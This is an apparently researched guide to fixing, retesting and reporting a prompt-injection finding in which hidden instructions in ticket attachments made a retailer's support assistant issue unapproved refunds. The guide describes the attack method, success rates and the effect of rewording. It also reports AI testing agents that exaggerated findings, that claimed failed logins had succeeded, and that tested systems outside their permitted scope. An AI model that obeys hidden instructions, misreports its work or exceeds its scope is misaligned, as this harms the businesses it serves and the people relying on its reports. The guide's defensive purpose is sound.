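Server-side authorisation means the refund service does these checks itself. It takes the customer's identity from the login session, not from anything the model writes. It then confirms that the order belongs to that customer, that the warehouse has received the goods, that nobody has already refunded the order, and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. Hidden text in an attachment can still change the model's request, but it cannot change the warehouse records that the service checks.

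The drawback is that some honest claims have no support in the records. A customer whose lamp arrived broken may have only a photograph. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests, because a false claim can look exactly like a true one. The retailer can't avoid this tradeoff, but it can send claims that the records don't support to an employee.

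Requiring an employee to approve every refund, the provisional fix for F-03, would be more expensive. If the shop pays 300 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to review, approval would take ten hours of staff time daily. OWASP advises testing whether false urgency, confusion or approval fatigue can get a bad request past a human reviewer. The approval screen should show the order and warehouse records, because a reviewer who sees only the assistant's summary is easier to mislead if the attacker has influenced it.

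The best recommendation for F-03 is therefore server-side authorisation for every refund, with employee approval when the records aren't enough to decide the claim. A better prompt and a filter are easy ways to reduce the number of bad requests, but the report shouldn't present either as the fix.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Nobody is promising the retailer a model that ignores hidden instructions any time soon. OpenAI counts prompt injection among the most significant risks to the agent in its Atlas browser and, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still described it as an "unresolved problem" in June. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that the defences tested so far only partly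 reduce the risk and that a better system prompt won't remove it.

Models are getting harder to trick, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more robust than any of its earlier models on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. But robustness in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A provider's report of zero successful attacks in one setting is therefore weak evidence that an assistant that reads receipts and pays refunds is secure.

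Limiting what the agent can do after someone has fooled the model gives better results. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a system that locks in the agent's planned actions before the agent reads any tool results. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's own request states the details that matter, such as the recipient and the amount. No attack succeeded in 13,935 test episodes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a way to prove this sort of security claim mathematically. It compares an agent with a reference version and counts the agent as secure if an injection reveals nothing that the reference version wouldn't already leak.

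CapLite wouldn't fix F-03, though, because it protects users from other people's text, and in F-03 the attacker is the user. A dishonest customer could type a request for a 200-dollar refund, and the payment would match the request. CapLite would be more useful against the untested attack in F-08, where a brand's care guide might contain instructions that the customer never saw.

The retailer can therefore claim to have eliminated one consequence of prompt injection, refunds that its records don't support, but not prompt injection itself.

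### From recommendation to repair

Scarfone and colleagues give four steps for carrying out a fix, starting with a trial on a test system that closely copies the live one. The retailer's developers could run last month's genuine refunds through the new check to see how many honest customers it would turn away. The trial reduces the risk of unexpected problems on the live system but doesn't remove it.

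The plan then goes to whoever controls changes to the system. At a minimum, the system's owner should approve the fix before anyone installs it. Managers may hesitate, so SP 800-115 suggests explaining why the change is necessary and comparing its cost with its benefit. For F-03, the head of support needs to agree because some customers will wait longer for their money.

After approval, the developers install the fix and someone verifies it through an audit, a retest or a signed statement from the staff responsible. The statement takes the least work, but NIST SP 800-115 warns that skipping technical verification is risky. A developer could truthfully sign that the new check is live while an older route into the refund service still bypasses it.

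The last step is to keep the POA&M current by marking each action as done, partly done or waiting for someone else. An entry for F-03 might look like this in early December:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | F-03: the refund service pays any request from the assistant's account up to 200 dollars |
| Root cause | Nobody required the service to check the customer's entitlement |
| Owner | The head of payments engineering, by name |
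| Tasks | Add the entitlement check, build a review screen for unclear claims, and review the assistant's other tools for the same flaw |
| Resources | Two developers for three weeks, and two days of testers' time |
| Milestones | Check working on the test system by 18 December 2026, owner's approval by 8 January 2027, live installation by 15 January |
| Completion date | 29 January 2027, after the retest |
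| Acceptance criterion | The service gives the expected result for every request in the direct test, and refuses or holds at least one refund request that the model makes after reading the original attachment |
| Interim measure | Refund tool off since 9 November |
| Status | Partly done: check written, trial under way |

The owner and the acceptance criterion go beyond NIST's definition of a POA&M. Without a criterion agreed in advance, the engineer with three failed uploads could still call the finding fixed.

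### Retesting the refund service

The retest depends on which part of the system the developers changed. The entitlement check is ordinary code, so the testers can use the direct test that OWASP recommends, sending requests to the check under the assistant's account without going through the model.

| Refund request sent to the service | Expected result |
|---|---|
| An order that belongs to another customer | Refuse |
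| An order that somebody has already refunded | Refuse |
| 200 dollars for goods that cost 40 | Refuse |
| Goods that the warehouse hasn't received | Hold for an employee |
| Two identical valid requests at the same moment | Pay once |
| Goods that the warehouse has received, for the correct amount | Pay |

The final row matters because a service that refused every request would pass most of the other rows. One attempt at each request is usually enough, except for the simultaneous pair, whose result may depend on timing. The testers should also look for other routes to the refund service and repeat the requests there.

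The testers still need to run the attack through the model to confirm that the live assistant uses the new check. A run in which the model ignores the attachment doesn't test the check, because no request reaches the refund service. It may take about 24 runs for one request to arrive, as with an engineer's replays. The testers can stop once the service has refused or held that request.

### Retesting a change to the model's behaviour

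If the developers had changed only the system prompt, the testers would have to infer from a series of failed attacks that the fix worked. Even with no fix, the attack in F-03 would fail twenty times in a row 7.8% of the time (0.88²⁰), so twenty failures are less convincing than they may look.

Testers commonly accept a 5% chance of being misled in this way. The number of clean runs, *n*, that they need to rule out a success rate *p* is:

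n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For F-03, this gives the same numbers as for an engineer's replays: 24 runs for a 12% rate, and 52 for 5.6%, the lower end of the original interval. With fewer than 52 runs, the true rate could have been near the bottom of the interval all along, and the new prompt could have done nothing.

Even 52 clean runs may not be enough to close the finding, because the attack could still succeed just over 5% of the time. At that rate, a thief who opened 50 tickets would have a better than 90% chance of getting at least one refund. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs. If the retailer could never reverse the loss, no practical number of clean runs would be reassuring, which is a strong reason to prefer a fix in ordinary code.

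The testers should choose the number of runs before they start, because an engineer who keeps uploading the file until 24 attempts in a row fail will eventually get that result without fixing anything. If the plan allows one refund, ruling out a 5.6% attack success rate takes 83 runs instead of 52.

A measured drop in the success rate also needs caution, because it can occur by chance. Going from 6 refunds in 50 runs to 2 in 50 is a two-thirds reduction, but if the new prompt had no effect and the eight refunds fell at random among the 100 runs, the retest would still contain two or fewer about 13% of the time. Rahman and Kim ran the same configuration twice, with 160 runs each time, and measured success rates of 32% and 40%.

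### When the testers can't repeat the original test

Scarfone and colleagues say that testers can verify a fix only with "a mirror copy of the original test". For F-03, this means using the same attachment, ticket text, type of account and grader. Because the new service may pay valid claims without involving an employee, the test orders should again be ones that don't qualify for a refund, so that any payment counts as a successful attack. The retailer must also switch the refund tool back on, at least in a test copy, because every attack will fail while it is off.

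The testers may be unable to reproduce the original model for the retest. They attacked the provider's 14 September version, which the provider could withdraw before the retest in January. If the replacement ignores the attachment, the attack will fail whether or not the developers' changes work.

The testers can separate the two explanations by running the attachment on the new model in a test copy without the fix. If refunds still appear, their rate becomes the new baseline for measuring the fix. If none appear in 52 runs, the finding should be marked "not reproduced on the current model" instead of "fixed", since the next version may follow the attachment's instructions again. The direct test of the refund service avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model.

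Repeating the exact original attack is also too narrow a retest for a change to the prompt or filter, since the developers may have blocked only the wording they were shown. When Rahman and Kim reworded one set of attacks, some versions never worked and others always did. The average success rate was 52%, but an attacker who tried three wordings had a 96% chance of finding one that worked. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant that resisted more than 99% of a fixed set of attacks, but nearly all the attacks succeeded when they were adapted to the assistant's context.

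The retest should therefore include new wordings that the testers write after the developers finish and keep secret until the test. If the testers run each wording ten times, they could find one that works often, but would easily miss one that works one time in twenty. The report should give the results for the original attachment separately, because only those can be compared with the 12%.

After the retest, developers can keep the attacks as regression tests. The direct requests take seconds, so developers can run them with every code change. Uploading the attachment 52 times is slower and may have to wait for a new release or model version. A single upload each night is a quick supplement. If the attack returned with a 12% success rate, the nightly uploads would miss it on most nights but have a 98% chance of catching it within a month.

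The retailer could detect new attempts at F-03 by setting an alert for when the service refuses a refund request from the assistant. David C expects attackers to need several tries to perfect an attack, so a burst of refusals might be the earliest sign of an attack.

### How often owners fix AI findings

The best available figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) reports that customers resolved only 21% of the serious findings in Cobalt's tests of language model applications, the lowest share for any type of test. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025), citing Cobalt's data, gives resolution rates of 69% for serious findings of all kinds, 68% for cloud flaws and more than 75% for API flaws.

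A year later, the figure for AI had risen to 38%, still the lowest of any type, according to the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026). Some of the rise may come from older findings that owners had more time to fix. Cyentia also reports that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but that figure describes organisations, so it isn't directly comparable with a share of AI findings.

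Cobalt has a commercial interest in these numbers. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, its chief technology officer responds to the low rate by recommending continuous penetration testing, which the company sells. Cyentia's analysis was independent, but it used Cobalt's data, and Cobalt's customers may not be typical. The gap between AI and other findings is probably too large to be explained by the sample alone.

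Cobalt blames the low rate mainly on flaws inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. The serious AI findings that customers did fix took an average of 19 days, faster than for any other type of test. This partly supports Cobalt's explanation, because it suggests that customers fixed the easy ones and left the rest. But the most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 AI tests, counting all levels of severity, was SQL injection (19.4%, compared with 11.5% for prompt injection), which an application's owner can fix without the model provider's help.

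How testers word a recommendation may also affect whether anyone acts on it. The retailer's own developers could start work right away on "Check the customer's entitlement in the refund service", whereas "Make the model resist hidden instructions" would leave the retailer waiting for its provider.

Executives may not notice if remediation stalls. In the survey for the 2026 report, 57% of executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of security practitioners agreed. Each status in the POA&M should therefore link to the retest results.

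### Recording the risk that remains

After the repair, the assistant may still obey a hidden instruction about one time in eight. If the retailer marks F-03 as "fixed" without explanation, readers may assume the model now resists such attacks. If it marks the whole finding as "risk accepted", they may think customers can still steal refunds. It is clearer to close F-03 and open a separate entry for the remaining weakness.

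Cobalt found that many companies accept AI risks in practice, sometimes without consciously deciding to. A written entry forces the decision. It should name a person with the authority to accept the loss, which excludes the testers, and give the reasons and an expiry date. After a successful retest, the retailer's entry might read:

> Accepted risk R-01 arises from F-03. The assistant can still follow instructions hidden in attachments, as it did in 6 of 50 runs in November 2026. The refund service now refuses or holds any refund that our records do not support, but hidden instructions could still make the assistant give false information or send unfounded claims to employees. The director of customer service accepts this risk until 30 June 2027 because we cannot repair the provider's model and expect any losses to be small. We will review it sooner if the provider replaces the model, the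 assistant gains a new tool, or employees receive more than 20 unfounded claims in a week.

Some risks are too serious for an entry like this. David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, it may not be a good use for a language model. The retailer could keep the assistant for answering questions and handle refunds through an ordinary web form.

OWASP suggests setting aside attacks whose risk the owner accepts, but keeping them in case circumstances change. If the retailer later lets the assistant change delivery addresses, the testers could adapt the attachment from F-03 to see whether it can redirect a parcel.

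## The executive summary and versions for different readers

The director of customer service, who has to sign off on the remaining risk from F-03, may read only the executive summary. Zeltser's *Security Assessment Report Template* says the summary "must stand on its own".

OWASP compares the executive summary to an elevator pitch. It should give executives the purpose of the test, the main findings in business terms, the strategic advice and what the test showed about their systems. It should leave out technical detail. The retailer's executives need to know that every new tool should pass a security review before the assistant can use it. They don't need to know which records the refund service should look up. Engineers can find that in F-03.

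OWASP also warns against jargon and "negative speculation", and suggests using a chart only when it is clearer than text. The summary can replace "indirect prompt injection" with "instructions hidden in an attachment". It should omit any claim that F-03 could destroy the retailer's reputation, because nothing in the test supports it.

### One score or a short statement

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a guide written by security practitioners, includes an overall risk score in the executive summary. In its example, the client scores 7, an elevated risk. The tester bases this score on one high-risk vulnerability, several medium-risk ones and a successful attack. The worst problem is a default password on the public website that gave access to sensitive documents.

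An executive responsible for thirty systems may not have time to study thirty summaries. With scores, the executive can quickly see which systems need attention and whether a system's score has fallen since last year. Testers also have to give an overall judgement, so the executive doesn't have to work out whether one High finding and one untested route amount to an emergency. Under PTES, the testers name the scoring method before the test, so they can't easily pick one later to suit the results.

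A score can improve just because the testers looked at less. Suppose they give the retailer's assistant a seven because of F-03, and the score falls to three once the developers repair the refund service. Nobody has tested the route through the brands' care guides (F-08), so it affected neither score, but an executive could easily assume that the three covers it. If the testers had skipped attachments, the assistant might have scored three from the start.

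The alternative is a few sentences on what an attacker could do, which defences held and what the testers did not try. An executive can act on each of these. But thirty such statements are hard to rank, and readers may think a defence that held in testing is guaranteed to hold again. Testers can make that misreading less likely by describing what they tried as well as the result. PTES similarly suggests reporting how many of the attempted attacks a defence blocked.

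PTES also calls for a written account of the client's overall security posture to accompany its score. A manager reading the specimen would learn from the explanation that a default password exposed sensitive documents, whereas the score of seven alone would show only that something was wrong.

Neither PTES nor Zeltser's template cites research on which format managers understand better. The retailer could run a small check by giving the draft to two executives who had no part in the test and asking what they would do next.

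The short statement is better for a single system. A company that has to rank many systems could add a score if it gives the method and date and lists untested areas in a separate column.

### Two summaries of the same test

The evidence doesn't support this summary of the retailer's test:

> We comprehensively tested the security of the support assistant. Attackers can take control of it and steal unlimited sums. The attack succeeds 72% of the time. Customer data is secure. Attachments are the only way to reach the refund tool. Moving to a newer model will remove the weakness. After that, the assistant will be safe to use.

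The testers could defend this one:

> From 2 to 13 November 2026, we tested whether customers could misuse the support assistant on the live website. Any customer could have obtained unapproved refunds of up to 200 dollars each by hiding instructions in a ticket attachment (F-03, rated High). Our attachment worked in 6 of 50 attempts, and a thief could have kept trying. We tried to open one customer's orders from another customer's account and failed. We did not have time to test whether brands could trigger refunds through the care guides they supply (F-08). The company switched off the assistant's refunds on 9 November and should keep them off until the payment service checks each one against order and warehouse records. Developers should also review every new tool for the same weakness before customers can use it.

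It is hard to call a test "comprehensive" when two rows of its coverage table are marked untested and four are marked partly tested. The second version includes the test's dates and purpose, so executives can see how old the results are and what the testers set out to learn.

The attachment made the assistant issue one type of payment, up to a fixed limit, but nobody took control of the assistant. A thief could repeat the attack, but "unlimited sums" suggests a single catastrophic loss. "Any customer" is a reasonable inference because the test accounts had no special access.

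The 72% is the estimated chance of at least one refund in ten attempts, but most readers would take it as the success rate for a single attempt. Readers can understand "6 of 50" without knowing statistics, and the confidence interval can stay in the detailed finding.

"Customer data is secure" covers every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of. The testers tried to use one of their two customer accounts to see the other's orders, so the second version covers only that attack.

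The sentence about attachments is probably the most dangerous, because it presents an untested route as safe. An executive who believed it might switch refunds back on as soon as the developers blocked attachments.

A newer model might still obey other attachments, so the second version makes the check in the payment service the condition for restoring refunds.

Nothing supports the promise that the assistant will be safe. The second version instead ends with a recommendation that addresses the root cause, which would still matter if the retailer abandoned refunds and gave the assistant another tool.

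### What each reader receives

Scarfone and colleagues expect several report formats partly because some readers have legal requirements of their own. Under the Federal Information Security Management Act, US agencies have to report evaluation findings, compliance with NIST standards, significant deficiencies and planned fixes. An engineer changing the payment code needs little of that. The retailer could divide its material like this:

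| Reader | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | The summary, the list of findings, the cost and date of each fix, and any risk they must accept | Attack text, full transcripts and customers' personal data |
| Engineers | Full findings for the systems they maintain, the target details and the coverage table, plus the attack text if they have to repeat the attack | Unmasked personal data, and attack text for other teams' systems |
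| Business customers | A letter with the test dates, scope, untested areas, serious findings still open and planned retest date | Reproduction steps, attack text, the system prompt and details of internal systems |
| Regulators | Whatever the law or the regulator's request specifies, with enough about scope and limitations to interpret it | Attack text and unrelated customers' data, unless the regulator is entitled to them and asks |

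The retailer's lawyers should check the versions for customers and regulators before anyone sends them.

A shorter version can leave out how an attack works, but it shouldn't change the conclusion. If a brand asks for evidence of security in late November, the retailer can withhold the hidden instructions behind F-03. But a letter saying that the test found "no outstanding serious issues" would be false if the refund service hasn't been fixed.

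F-08 is more awkward to disclose because the brands reading the letter could carry out the attack themselves. The retailer can honestly write "We did not test content that suppliers provide" without giving them instructions. It should be more careful about adding that the content might trigger refunds, at least until the developers have installed the new check.

All the versions should use the same finding numbers and carry the version number of the full report.

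### Protecting the evidence

A complete report would give an attacker what NIST SP 800-115 calls a "blueprint and roadmap". The guide makes testers responsible for storing the data securely, on a drive or system that is separate from everyday networks and open only to people who need it. It also recommends encrypting the data and protecting it with a different login from the computer's own. Testers can send the results as encrypted files or over an encrypted connection, or deliver them by hand or post.

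In an AI test, the passages that the software retrieved for the model may also contain personal information that OWASP wants masked, such as a real customer's address, even if the attack had nothing to do with addresses. The testers can use a consistent label for each person, such as "Customer A", so that an engineer can still tell when the assistant showed one customer's order to another. Masking a file changes its hash, so the testers should keep the original in the restricted evidence store.

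SP 800-115 doesn't set a retention period, and tells organisations to put one in the assessment plan if no other rule applies. The retailer needs the original attachment for its January retest, and perhaps until the accepted risk expires in June, but every extra copy could leak. The testers could hand over the evidence with the final report and destroy their own copies after the retest. Some organisations forbid outside testers to keep any data after submitting the report. In that case, SP 800-115 says someone from the organisation should verify that the testers have wiped it.

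Recovery software can restore files after ordinary deletion, so deleting them isn't enough. SP 800-115 takes its terms from another NIST publication, SP 800-88. "Clearing" a drive, for example by overwriting it, prevents recovery with ordinary software. "Purging" it should prevent recovery even by a specialist laboratory, and shredding or melting it makes it unusable. These descriptions date from 2008, so testers should check the current edition of SP 800-88 before choosing a method.

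The testers can't delete every copy of the test data themselves. The model provider may have kept the prompts, and the 50 attachments with hidden instructions remain in the retailer's ticket system until somebody removes them. If the retailer later lets the assistant search old tickets, the assistant could read those instructions again. The plan should name the person who will delete the test tickets and record how long the provider keeps prompts.

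Harmful replies need similar care. Suppose the assistant told a tester how to disable a heater's safety switch. An engineer may need the exact words to judge whether a later reply is equally dangerous, but an executive only needs to know that the advice could have started a fire. The finding can summarize the reply in one sentence and refer to the full text in a restricted annex.

Some of the AI system's output may be illegal to possess or too dangerous to copy. NIST SP 800-115 recommends involving lawyers in intrusive tests and says that the legal department may set the rules for handling data. Before the test starts, the rules of engagement should specify what testers may save, when they must stop and whom they must call.

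### Where to put working attack text

Engineers need the exact wording of an attack to replicate a finding, which is a good argument for printing that wording in the report. If it appears only in an annex and the annex goes missing, nobody can repeat the finding.

But reports get passed around, and a thief may still find the hidden instructions in F-03 useful after the repair, since they might work with little change on another shop's assistant.

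Attack text quoted in the report can itself act as a prompt injection. If an executive pastes the report into an AI assistant and asks for a summary, the assistant might follow the instructions in that text instead of summarising them. The same can happen with a drafting tool that reads the testers' raw evidence.

The attack text therefore belongs in a restricted annex, an encrypted file separate from the report. F-03 can describe the method in general terms and give the file's hash, its evidence number and the name of the person who controls access. The few engineers who need to repeat the attack can then get the exact file.

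### Reports that AI tools draft

CREST, an industry body that accredits testing firms, published *AI in Penetration Testing* in March 2026. It found that 47% of organisations said they used AI for reporting, while only 9% said they used autonomous agents to test.

The attraction is saving time. Infosec Institute's *The art of writing penetration test reports* puts writing at 40–50% of an engagement, although this is one practitioner's estimate. That would be four or five days of the retailer's ten-day test. Halving the writing time would free at least two days, which the testers could have used for the care guides, but they would need some of that time to check the draft.

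*Perancangan dan Pengembangan Sistem Otomatisasi Laporan Penetration Testing Berbasis CVE* (Limbong, 2026) tested two models that wrote reports from scan results for two known flaws. The thesis compared the reports' structure, formatting, length in tokens and production time, and found that one model was faster and the other more descriptive. These measures don't show whether a report is accurate, so they would not reveal a fluent report about a flaw that didn't exist.

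#### How a suspicion becomes a finding

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the benefits and the errors. It describes an experiment in which 40 testers, paired by experience, each attacked an identical copy of a network for eight hours. One tester in each pair could use an AI coding agent. Those testers averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for the others, and all 20 also used the AI when preparing their reports.

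Reviewers examined 411 claimed findings from the AI-assisted group and rejected 25.5% of them. The totals imply that they rejected about 19% of the 139 claims from the other group. Although the rates are fairly close, the AI-assisted group created more work for reviewers, who had to reject roughly 105 of its claims and 27 of the other group's. Not all of these claims were false, because reviewers also rejected claims that merely extended another finding.

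A draft report can exaggerate a finding. In one case, an AI agent suspected a flaw in the password reset of JumpServer, a program for managing access to other machines. Its report described the flaw as an account takeover, though nobody had reset a password or logged in to an account. Another tester found the same suspected flaw and told the AI to state that the attack was incomplete, and the submitted report included that statement. Other drafts attributed problems to the wrong machine or left out earlier results.

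The retailer's testers could run into the same problem with F-08. They might note that a care guide could contain hidden instructions and that they hadn't tested this. If they asked for a punchier draft, they might get "Brands can trigger unauthorised refunds through care guides", which sounds like a confirmed finding.

An agent that runs the tests can also introduce errors before anyone starts writing the report. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents and ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Two versions of their agent, ARTEMIS, each submitted 11 findings; 82% of one version's findings were valid, and 55% of the other's. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings.

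ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned "200 OK", a standard code for a successful web request, but the logins had failed and the server had sent the agent back to the login page. The better version of ARTEMIS still outscored nine of the ten professionals overall, so a strong tester can produce an unreliable report. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may make this mistake less often.

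A clean report from an agent also deserves caution. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) found that every combination of agent and model it evaluated missed many known flaws. Pooling the findings from three runs nearly doubled the share of known flaws that one combination found, with comparatively few false alarms, but false alarms accumulated for some other combinations.

Agents may also test systems without permission. Yu and colleagues recorded out-of-scope testing by 15 of the 20 AI-assisted testers and only 2 of the other 20. When an agent runs the test, the report should therefore list every system the agent contacted, using network records instead of the agent's own account.

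#### Checking the draft

The most useful safeguard is to attach an evidence number to every factual statement. Yu and colleagues kept 2,250 files from the AI-assisted tests, and the evidence for a single finding was often scattered across several of them. They then recommended links of this kind. A reviewer checking the JumpServer claim this way would have looked for a record of a successful password reset or login and found none. Software can check that an evidence number exists, but a person should check that the record supports the statement.

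The testers should also label each weakness as confirmed or unconfirmed before giving it to the drafting tool, and should not let the tool change the label. "Not tested" can remain a separate label for F-08. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes a similar rule for software flaws, in which a coding agent tries to run the attack and the report lists any conditions the agent couldn't resolve.

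Repeating the attack is a better check than asking a second model to read the draft, because the report itself may bias the reviewer, as the same paper warns. In Yu and colleagues' study, one tester could not reproduce a reported attack, and the AI then corrected both the attack code and the report.

A named person should approve the final text. PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) sets this rule for assessments of companies that handle payment cards. AI may suggest wording, but the lead assessor must approve it and the firm must check it against the raw data. CREST has a comparable standard for penetration testing firms that use AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* describes it as an optional addition to CREST's accreditation, launched in July 2026. Kucinic's *How Does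 Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?* says the standard leaves validation and severity ratings to qualified testers and requires an expert to review every report. Kucinic works for a testing firm that promotes its compliance with CREST's rules.

A signature has limited value if the person signing has only an afternoon to check 400 claims. The testers should set aside time for the review. They could also send the retailer a draft, which Zeltser's *Tips for Creating a Strong Cybersecurity Assessment Report* suggests as a way to weed out false positives.

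The client should also know what the tool did. The PCI Security Standards Council tells assessors to obtain consent before they use AI tools with a client's data. CREST adds in its AI principles, updated in May 2026, that firms should tell clients whether anyone may use their data to train models or move it to another jurisdiction. The retailer's report might include this statement:

> An AI tool drafted the executive summary and the descriptions of findings from masked evidence. It did not run any attacks, assign severity ratings or decide which findings were confirmed. The lead tester, named on page 2, compared every factual statement with the evidence cited and approved this report. The retailer agreed to this use on 30 October 2026. The tool's supplier must not train models on the data and must delete it within 30 days.

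The retailer should ask for evidence numbers even if nobody used AI, because reviewers also rejected about one in five claims from the testers who worked without it.
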